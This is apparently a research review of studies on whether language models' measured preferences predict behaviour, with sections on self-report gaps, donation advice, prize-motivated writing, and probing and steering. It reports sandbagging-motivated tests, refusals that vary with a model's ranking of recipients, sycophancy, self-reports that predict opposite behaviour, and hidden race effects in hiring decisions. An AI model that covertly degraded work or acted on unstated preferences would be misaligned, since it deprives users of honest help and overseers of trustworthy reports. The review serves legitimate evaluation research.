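Reliability is how well a measure would correlate with a repeat of itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency scores of 0.550 and 0.762 can roughly stand in for it. With reliabilities that low, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.58, far above the −0.318 that Chiu and colleagues found, so random error can't fully explain their result. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reached a similar result for habits such as caution. Models' descriptions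 of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' answers, and correcting for unreliable measures left the correlations for four of the five habits near zero.

Systematic error is harder to rule out. Forced answers and doubtful labels can distort a ranking in the same way every time, so repeating the test won't expose the distortion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly criticises tests of behaviour, many of which use items that nobody has independently shown to measure the intended trait. People's results also suggest that the tests contribute to the gap between stated values and choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire and a set of dilemmas. The average correlation between the two was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so a modest gap on these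 tests is not unique to language models.

For the LitmusValues rankings, systematic error is the best-supported explanation of the gap, because changing the questions alone moved one model's correlation from 0.2 to 0.7. Context probably explains some of the remaining gap, and there is little evidence of insincerity. Researchers could learn more by asking a model to predict what it will do in particular cases, then observing what it does in separate conversations. The model has to carry out the choices, because predicting an answer to a described dilemma is almost the same task as answering it. If the predictions are right but the general ranking is wrong, the ranking is a poor summary of values that depend on context. If the predictions are also wrong, the model may not know how it chooses, or it may be hiding it.

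## Whether measured preferences predict other behaviour

Users usually ask a model for advice, a translation or working code, and rarely ask it to rank values or settle a dilemma. A preference matters to them only if it changes what they get. Researchers can test whether it does by measuring the preference in one setting and then looking for it in a separate one, where nobody asks the model to express it.

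Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran such a test out of concern about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a task than one could. A model can't sandbag in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences affect its work. Their test measured whether preferences have this effect, but did not measure sandbagging itself.

### Advice about donations

One study measured the preferences of five unnamed models over 72 potential donation recipients. The models compared every pair, and separately ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In new conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. Other users asked for help with a reading question and said that if the answer was correct, they would donate the prize to a named recipient.

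The table shows how closely each behaviour followed the model's ranking. Positive numbers mean the model recommended higher-ranked recipients more often, refused less often when they were involved, or answered more accurately on their behalf.

| Model | Donation advice | Fewer refusals to advise | Accuracy on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
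| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The correlations for advice are extremely high, but the two questions behind them are so similar that the test is closer to asking one question twice than to predicting a new behaviour. To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". Anyone who thinks that donations should do good will give the same answer when asked where to donate. The researchers also described the matter as subjective in both prompts and asked for a reasonable answer anyway. The advice matched the pairwise preferences even better than the two preference measures matched each other, though the comparison between the two measures covered only half the recipients.

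It also leaves open whether the models were expressing a value or a belief about which recipient does more good. A harder test would be to ask the models for advice to which impact is irrelevant, such as which of two charities would be the better place to learn bookkeeping. If a model still recommended the charity it ranked higher for impact, the ranking would be influencing its answer to a different question.

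The result matters either way to someone deciding where to donate, because the AI's advice follows a ranking that they haven't seen and may not agree with.

### Refusals and reading questions

The refusals are more surprising because declining to answer isn't an obvious way to express a view about impact. The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with how they ranked the recipients. Three of the models said the decision was a personal one in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals involving the most preferred quarter of recipients. For the least preferred quarter, they said this in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals and appealed to neutrality in another 27 to 30 per cent. The appeals to neutrality fit the explanation that training made the models cautious about controversial recipients.

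On the reading questions, Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred. The effect was tiny; Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and the other two models showed no clear relationship. The researchers had decided in advance to count an effect in two of the five models as only weak evidence.

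The models had little opportunity to try harder on these questions, because the prompt allowed only "True" or "False" and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. A model could still refuse, and Model C did so more often for recipients it ranked low. For those recipients, it was also more likely to object that helping would be cheating or that it didn't support them. The user was entering the same competition whoever got the money, so concern about cheating can't fully explain the difference. Model D refused more often for recipients it ranked high, the opposite of what it had done when giving donation advice.

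Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks, in which models used tools to research questions or solve hacking puzzles. They compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite and found no significant differences. But they had only 400 attempts at the hacking puzzles in each group. If a model solves 80 per cent of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, even if every attempt is independent. The comparison therefore could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one on reading questions. When they reanalysed the reading questions using only these ten recipients, Model B's effect was no longer significant either.

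### Offering a model what it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* has a better test of whether preferences affect the quality of work. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what would happen if the model did it well:

1. Use forced choices to rank outcomes for each of seven models. The outcomes were political policies or numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species.
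2. Pick one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third of the same ranking.
3. Give the model a writing task, framed as a competition, and say that a sponsor will fund the outcome if its entry wins. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.
4. Ask for a second entry with the other outcome as the prize.
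5. Have three judge models compare the two entries in both orders, without seeing the prizes.

If the models cared about the prizes, their entries for the preferred outcomes should have won more often. The judges rated more than half of the 8,400 pairs as ties. The table gives the results for the rest, along with three controls and a comparison with an ordinary prize. Averages weight each combination of model and task equally.

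| Entry written with | Compared with | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An exhortation to do its best | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| A description of the model as "world-class" | A description of it as "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| A high-ranked outcome | Funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

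The null result in the top row would be uninformative if the judges could not tell good entries from bad ones, or if the models wrote equally well whatever the prompt. Both are unlikely, because the exhortation improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task while the prize stayed the same. The models were also not already doing their best for any good cause, since adding the exhortation to the children's hospital prompt improved their work. Replacing the hospital with a high-ranked outcome did not.

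Models might also have ignored the sentence about the prize, but this is less likely because harmful causes in the same competition made the entries worse, even after the researchers removed refusals. The models could therefore vary the quality of their work, the judges could detect the difference, and at least some prizes had an effect, so a preference that strongly motivated the models should have been visible. The interval allows a win rate of up to 53.6 per cent, so a small effect is possible, at most about a seventh of the exhortation's.

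Exhortation made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. But it also improved features such as the depth of an essay's argument and the fluency of a translation, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Offering preferred prizes did not reliably change any of these features.

Much of the difference between high-ranked and low-ranked prizes was in the number of lives saved, because the models almost always ranked a larger number of people from the same group higher. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the preferences between nationalities that make some rankings disturbing. But if the models don't write better to save more people, it is hard to see why they would write better to save people of one nationality rather than another.

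### Stakes and belief

Zhou and Ackerman found no significant trend towards more wins as the gap in utility grew, which suggests that low-value prizes don't explain the result. Even saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with no prize. The test of utility gaps is weaker than it looks, because they collected the forced choices at a temperature of zero, so two outcomes can be far apart in the ranking even if the model barely distinguishes between them.

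The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3 per cent. The researchers attribute this to political policies that the models ranked low, and say that high-ranked policies did no better than an unspecified prize. A nationwide ban on abortion was among the three lowest-ranked policies for at least five of the seven models. If they are right, the models did slightly worse work for outcomes they disliked but no better work for outcomes they liked. That would fit the result for harmful causes, and it is a small exception to the claim that the rankings had no effect.

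A more serious objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. An essay competition that saves 1,000 people from a terminal illness is implausible, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. When readers raised this, the researchers replied that the harmful causes still changed the writing, even though they were part of the same implausible story. They also had two other models read the reasoning text, in which the tested models seemed to take the offer seriously much more often than they expressed doubt.

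I don't think the harmful causes settle whether the model believes the offers. A model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons may write less well whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it thinks anyone will build one. The exhortation doesn't require belief in the sponsor either, since a model can follow an instruction to try harder without thinking that anything is at stake. A good prize, by contrast, may work only if the model believes in it. The reasoning text is better evidence, but a model can doubt an offer without writing down its doubt.

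More realistic prompts would help. One reader suggested a student who needs to pass a class on the way to a career in saving giant pandas. This is easier to believe than the sponsor, but it lowers the stakes, since one person's career may do little for pandas. The researchers reply that they had to balance realism against the risk of hinting at the behaviour they were looking for.

The choice of task also matters. Before settling on writing, the researchers tried exhortations on standard science, mathematics and coding tests and found no improvement. If a model already does all it can on such tests, better prizes can't raise its score. A null result on these tests, and perhaps on the tool-using tasks of Slama and colleagues, is therefore much less informative than one on essays.

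### Ranking an outcome and being moved by it

A translator may think one client's cause is much better than another's and still translate equally well for both. Her ranking is sincere, and she would act on it if asked which cause to support, but it doesn't affect her translations because she applies the same professional standard to everyone. Ranking an outcome is different from being motivated to work for it, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

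Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that a model's preferences motivate it, and that preferences that look dangerous are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks, but the second needs more care, because a biased ranking can do harm even if it doesn't motivate the model. For example, a system that allocates scarce medicine might use the ranking to break ties.

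Slama and colleagues raise two possible explanations for the null result. The rankings may be shallow associations that affect only answers about rankings. Or the models, like the translator, may have preferences that helpfulness training keeps out of their work. The researchers point out that in the second case the preferences could reappear where that training is weaker or the situation is ambiguous. Comparing models with more and less of this training would help decide between the two explanations.

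Outcomes can affect some outputs. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities, and in some prompts the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer was above a threshold. All the models they tested showed some bias from the donation. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusted its estimates upwards when a high answer would lead to the good donation and downwards when a low one would. This doesn't contradict the essay results, because the bet specifies which answers would lead to the donation, while "write a better essay" doesn't specify any particular change. The causes were also plainly good or bad, so the bias doesn't necessarily reflect a ranking specific to each model.

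### Reported motivation

A reader suggested *Motivation in Large Language Models*, by Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), as a counterexample to the null result. The researchers asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, they told the models to choose one of two tasks and do it, but stopped them once they had chosen. When a model chose the same task in both repetitions, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Motivation ratings also had a correlation of 0.33 with a judge's overall score for the models' work.

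The second correlation is weak evidence that motivation improves work, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A model can't count to a billion in one answer, so it will score badly on that task however motivated it is. The ratings also partly reflected ability, since low ones often came with remarks that a task was illegal or beyond the model. Ackerman similarly replied that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. He and Zhou avoided this problem by changing the prize while keeping the task the same.

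Nahum and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the sentence before a task. Promising $1,000 for success made models more likely to select a task, but such promises did not reliably improve their work on it. Calling the task meaningless or futile reduced effort and quality in all five models, though the futile version included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction. As with the competition prizes, worsening the work was easier than improving it.

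### When self-reports predict behaviour

In all of these studies, the researchers measured preferences and behaviour in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues show why this matters. They gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions in a particular task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards cautiously in a gambling game. They then observed the models doing the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. They varied the temperature, random seed and standing instructions to get about 54 pairs of reports and behaviour for each model.

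| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the relationship between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the model could not see its questionnaire answers. Its self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (correlation 0.59), but its behaviour was not (−0.02). The questionnaire described a policy, and models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. A researcher who ran the test only in a single conversation would have mistaken this effect for a stable disposition.

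When tested on stereotypes, the models behaved almost the same in both arrangements, and the versions of a model that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Their reports therefore predict behaviour, but in the opposite direction from the intention they state.

When self-reports and behaviour came from separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship between the two across all four tasks. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the link with behaviour. These correlations compare versions of the same model, so they don't establish whether a model that reports more honesty than other models is more honest. A model that was equally honest in every version would show no correlation.

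### Choosing and trying harder

Measured preferences predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. They predict the advice models give, the requests they refuse and the tasks they choose, including when Wang and colleagues required models to perform the tasks. Preferences fitted to one economic game also helped to predict moves in others. The evidence on whether preferences affect the quality of work is weak and mostly negative.

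The same slight preference could explain both the strong correlation with advice and the lack of a visible effect on essays. If a model's score for one charity is just above its score for another, at a low temperature it will recommend that charity nearly every time. An equally slight preference has no such effect on an essay, because an essay results from hundreds of small choices about words, few of them connected with the prize.

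The competition itself may also have hidden an effect, because the prize gives a model a reason to write better only if it believes in the sponsor and thinks its entry could win. A translation task could test this. A researcher could ask a model to translate the same fundraising letter under two descriptions. In one, a charity that the model ranks high or low wrote the letter and needs the translation. In the other, the letter is an exercise, and a sponsor will pay the charity if the translation wins a competition. If the charity's rank affects the work only when the charity needs the translation, the competition probably hid the preference in the essays. If the rank affects neither translation, the competition is unlikely to explain the null result.

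## Evidence from inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't rule out every rival explanation for a model's choices. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while making a choice. If they find a signal that is high for everything the model favours, whatever the topic, and altering it changes the model's choices, then a habit tied to particular words becomes a less likely explanation.

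### Probes and steering vectors

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. Google's Gemma-3-27B uses 5,376 numbers per token. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something. To build one for preferences, a researcher records the activations for many tasks with known utilities, then chooses weights so that the sum comes close to each task's utility. A probe has so many weights that it can fit its training examples by luck, so the researcher tests how well it predicts the utilities of new tasks.

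A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds one from questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week. The researcher runs each question through the model twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, records the activations at the answer letter, and subtracts the patient set from the impatient set. The researcher builds the vector from 250 such samples. Adding it to the activations during a new question should make the model more likely to choose the impatient answer. The control vectors that changed choices in allocation games work in a similar way.

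If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the two basic interventions are

steering: h′ = h + c × v

removal: h′ = h − (h · v) × v

Here c sets the strength of the steering, and h · v measures how much of the direction is already present.

Experiments of this kind can support three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The signal predicts the choice.
- The signal causes the choice.
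- The signal represents the chosen option as good.

*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models write "men and women" or "women and men" in several languages. The strength of this preference can be read from the activations, and steering changes it. These results don't show that the model thinks better of whichever group it names first, so a preference found in the activations isn't necessarily a value.

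### Predicting which task a model picks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a preference signal in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the pairs from a pool of 6,000 that included ordinary user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They used these choices to fit a utility for each task, then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each task's text.

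On 1,000 new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, which suggests that the probe wasn't just recognising topics, for example by learning that the model likes fiction. The probes also predicted the utilities better than one trained on the output of a separate program that represents the content of text but doesn't choose between tasks.

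The researchers then tested whether the signal tracks the preferences of the assistant or of whatever character the model is playing. They gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have a correlation no higher than that with the sadist's utilities. The assistant's probe reached 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it suggests that the two characters partly share a signal for preference even though they prefer different things.

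The result may not hold when training, rather than a prompt, creates the character. The researchers trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, and the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with that version's preferences. Versions of a smaller Llama model trained to have various characters gave better results. The failure on Qwen matters because a developer would most want a probe to work on a model whose values had changed in training.

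### Steering a choice and removing the signal

To test whether the signal can change choices, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the chance that Gemma picked the steered task from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. A random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing some results, but an effect this large is very unlikely to be luck. They could also make the sadist persona pick harmless tasks, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona more closely.

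The same method barely worked on Qwen, where it moved the chance by about 6 percentage points. Qwen was much harder to steer even though its probe was more accurate, but that pilot used only ten pairs of tasks.

Steering shows that a signal can change a choice, but not that the model normally relies on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same. They suggest that the model spreads the choice over many directions, or that one direction among 5,376 is too small to matter. The second explanation fits poorly with their control, in which removing a single random direction changed between 4 and 25 per cent of choices.

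Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found the same split in a text maze. A wind carries the model onto a tile worth either plus or minus 15 points, sometimes after a warning three moves ahead. They extracted a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones in Qwen3-4B. Steering along it changed 3.8 per cent of the model's moves, while random directions changed at most 1 per cent and a warning of a bad outcome changed about 41 per cent. Removing the direction left the difference between the effects of good and bad warnings almost intact (0.303 compared with 0.313).

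Training made the model more dependent on the direction. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference by 2 per cent before reinforcement learning in the maze and by 19 per cent afterwards. A signal that has little effect on a model's choices at one stage of training may therefore matter more later.

### Names on a CV

Removing a signal worked much better in a hiring study. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

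With simple prompts, the models treated the candidates almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details to the prompts, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

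Part of the change may come from how selective the models were. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87 per cent of candidates with simple prompts but 40 per cent with realistic ones. Under a logistic formula, the same slight preference would produce a gap about twice as wide at 40 per cent as at 87 per cent. Mistral's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11, so selectivity can't explain the whole increase.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. This was true even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions depending on the name. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her government IT experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly on the grounds that the same experience was mostly in government.

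Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models:

1. Record the average activations for texts about Black and white people, and do the same for women and men. These texts came from a separate, artificial dataset.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction for race and a direction for gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
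4. While the model reads a CV, move its activations to that midpoint at every token and layer.

They used the midpoint because setting the directions to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

The edit, which was built from explicit information about race, also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of an alumni network, at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. If the models had been favouring a college for its prestige, the edit should have had little effect. The models therefore seem to have inferred the candidates' race and acted on it.

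The edit was not perfectly targeted. Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Raising one group to the other's level would have raised the average by only half the gap between them, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient overall. Its MMLU score fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

The paired CVs show that the name and pronouns caused the different decisions, and the edit shows that their influence passes through internal signals for race and gender. But these signals describe the candidate and don't evaluate anyone, so the edit doesn't reveal why the model favoured some candidates. Similarly, covering the name on a CV would stop a recruiter from using it, but wouldn't reveal why the recruiter had favoured some names.

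The models may value helping disadvantaged groups, or believe that a Black candidate with the same CV has overcome more and is therefore stronger. The instructions against bias may also have made them overcorrect, even though some explicitly forbade favouring disadvantaged groups. Running the realistic prompts without any such instructions would help test this explanation.

### Does the signal mean "good"?

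Gilg and colleagues argue that their direction represents tasks as good or bad, because its score for a task changes when the model's preferences change. Harmful requests scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones when Gemma played the assistant, and 1.2 points higher when it played the sadist. The scores from the text program did not reverse. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them painfully dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task matching that interest had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks.

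The reversal for harmful requests, however, appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the signal after a response instead of after the request. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, and reverses when the model plays a liar. That could mean that the assistant favours truth and the liar favours falsehood, but a reversal can also come from the words in the conversation, since the text program's scores reversed too when the prompt contained an instruction to lie.

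The maze experiment gives another reason for caution, because the direction seems to reflect what the model was told as well as how things turned out. The direction worked about equally well whether the model was given its score as a number or a sentence, as a signal for good outcomes should. But a direction fitted to episodes with a warning lost 45 to 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy in episodes without one, even though the model was shown the same final score in both. When Li and colleagues swapped the good and bad warnings in the transcripts, the signal after the wind struck was reversed. The direction could still reflect evaluation, since people also feel differently about a loss they expected.

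In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) started with a direction that already had a plausible meaning, built from passages about positive states such as contentment and negative ones such as dread. A model wrote about two zones with meaningless names, and they steered it along this direction only while it reread what it had written about one of them. They then turned the steering off, asked the model where to continue, and compared the probabilities it gave the two names. The text was the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the stored activations.

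In five of seven models, positive steering made the steered zone more attractive and negative steering made it less attractive. Gemma-3-27B, which Gilg and colleagues had steered easily, was one of the two exceptions. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and steering also changed the models' predictions of what a stranger would choose. The models therefore seem to have stored something about the zone rather than a record of their own experience. This could be a representation of the zone as good or a looser association with pleasant things.

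Labeling an internal signal "value" does not show that it drives a model's choices. Steering the direction in *The Value Axis* (2026) changes how confident a model says it is and how often it backtracks, but raising an option's score in the user's text does not make the model pick that option more often.

The table separates steering from removal because their results differ so much. A dash marks a claim that the experiments above did not test.

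| Study | Predicts the choice | Steering changes the choice | Removal changes the choice | Represents the option as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma | Yes | Yes, strongly | Hardly | Some good evidence |
| Gilg and colleagues, Qwen | Yes | Hardly | — | Weaker evidence |
| Li and colleagues | — | Yes, slightly | Hardly, until further training | Partly, but depends on earlier warnings |
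| Karvonen and Marks | — | — | Yes, strongly | No, represents race and gender |
| Berg and Kaiser | — | Yes, in five of seven models | — | Some evidence |

Internal signals may also help to distinguish values from beliefs. *Social Priors* uses a truth probe to check whether training copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about users had changed the copies' beliefs. The researchers fitted the probe to the original model using simple statements about cities and translations. In each trained copy, the probe scored claims from that copy's own documents as truer than the competing claims, so the training seems to have changed beliefs. Steering the copies along emotion-related directions left most of the differences in trust between them in place.

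This doesn't show that the copies' values stayed the same. Gemma's preference direction also separates true statements from false ones, so a probe for truth might partly pick up preference. Researchers could check this by applying both the truth probe and the preference probe to true but unwelcome statements and false but appealing ones.
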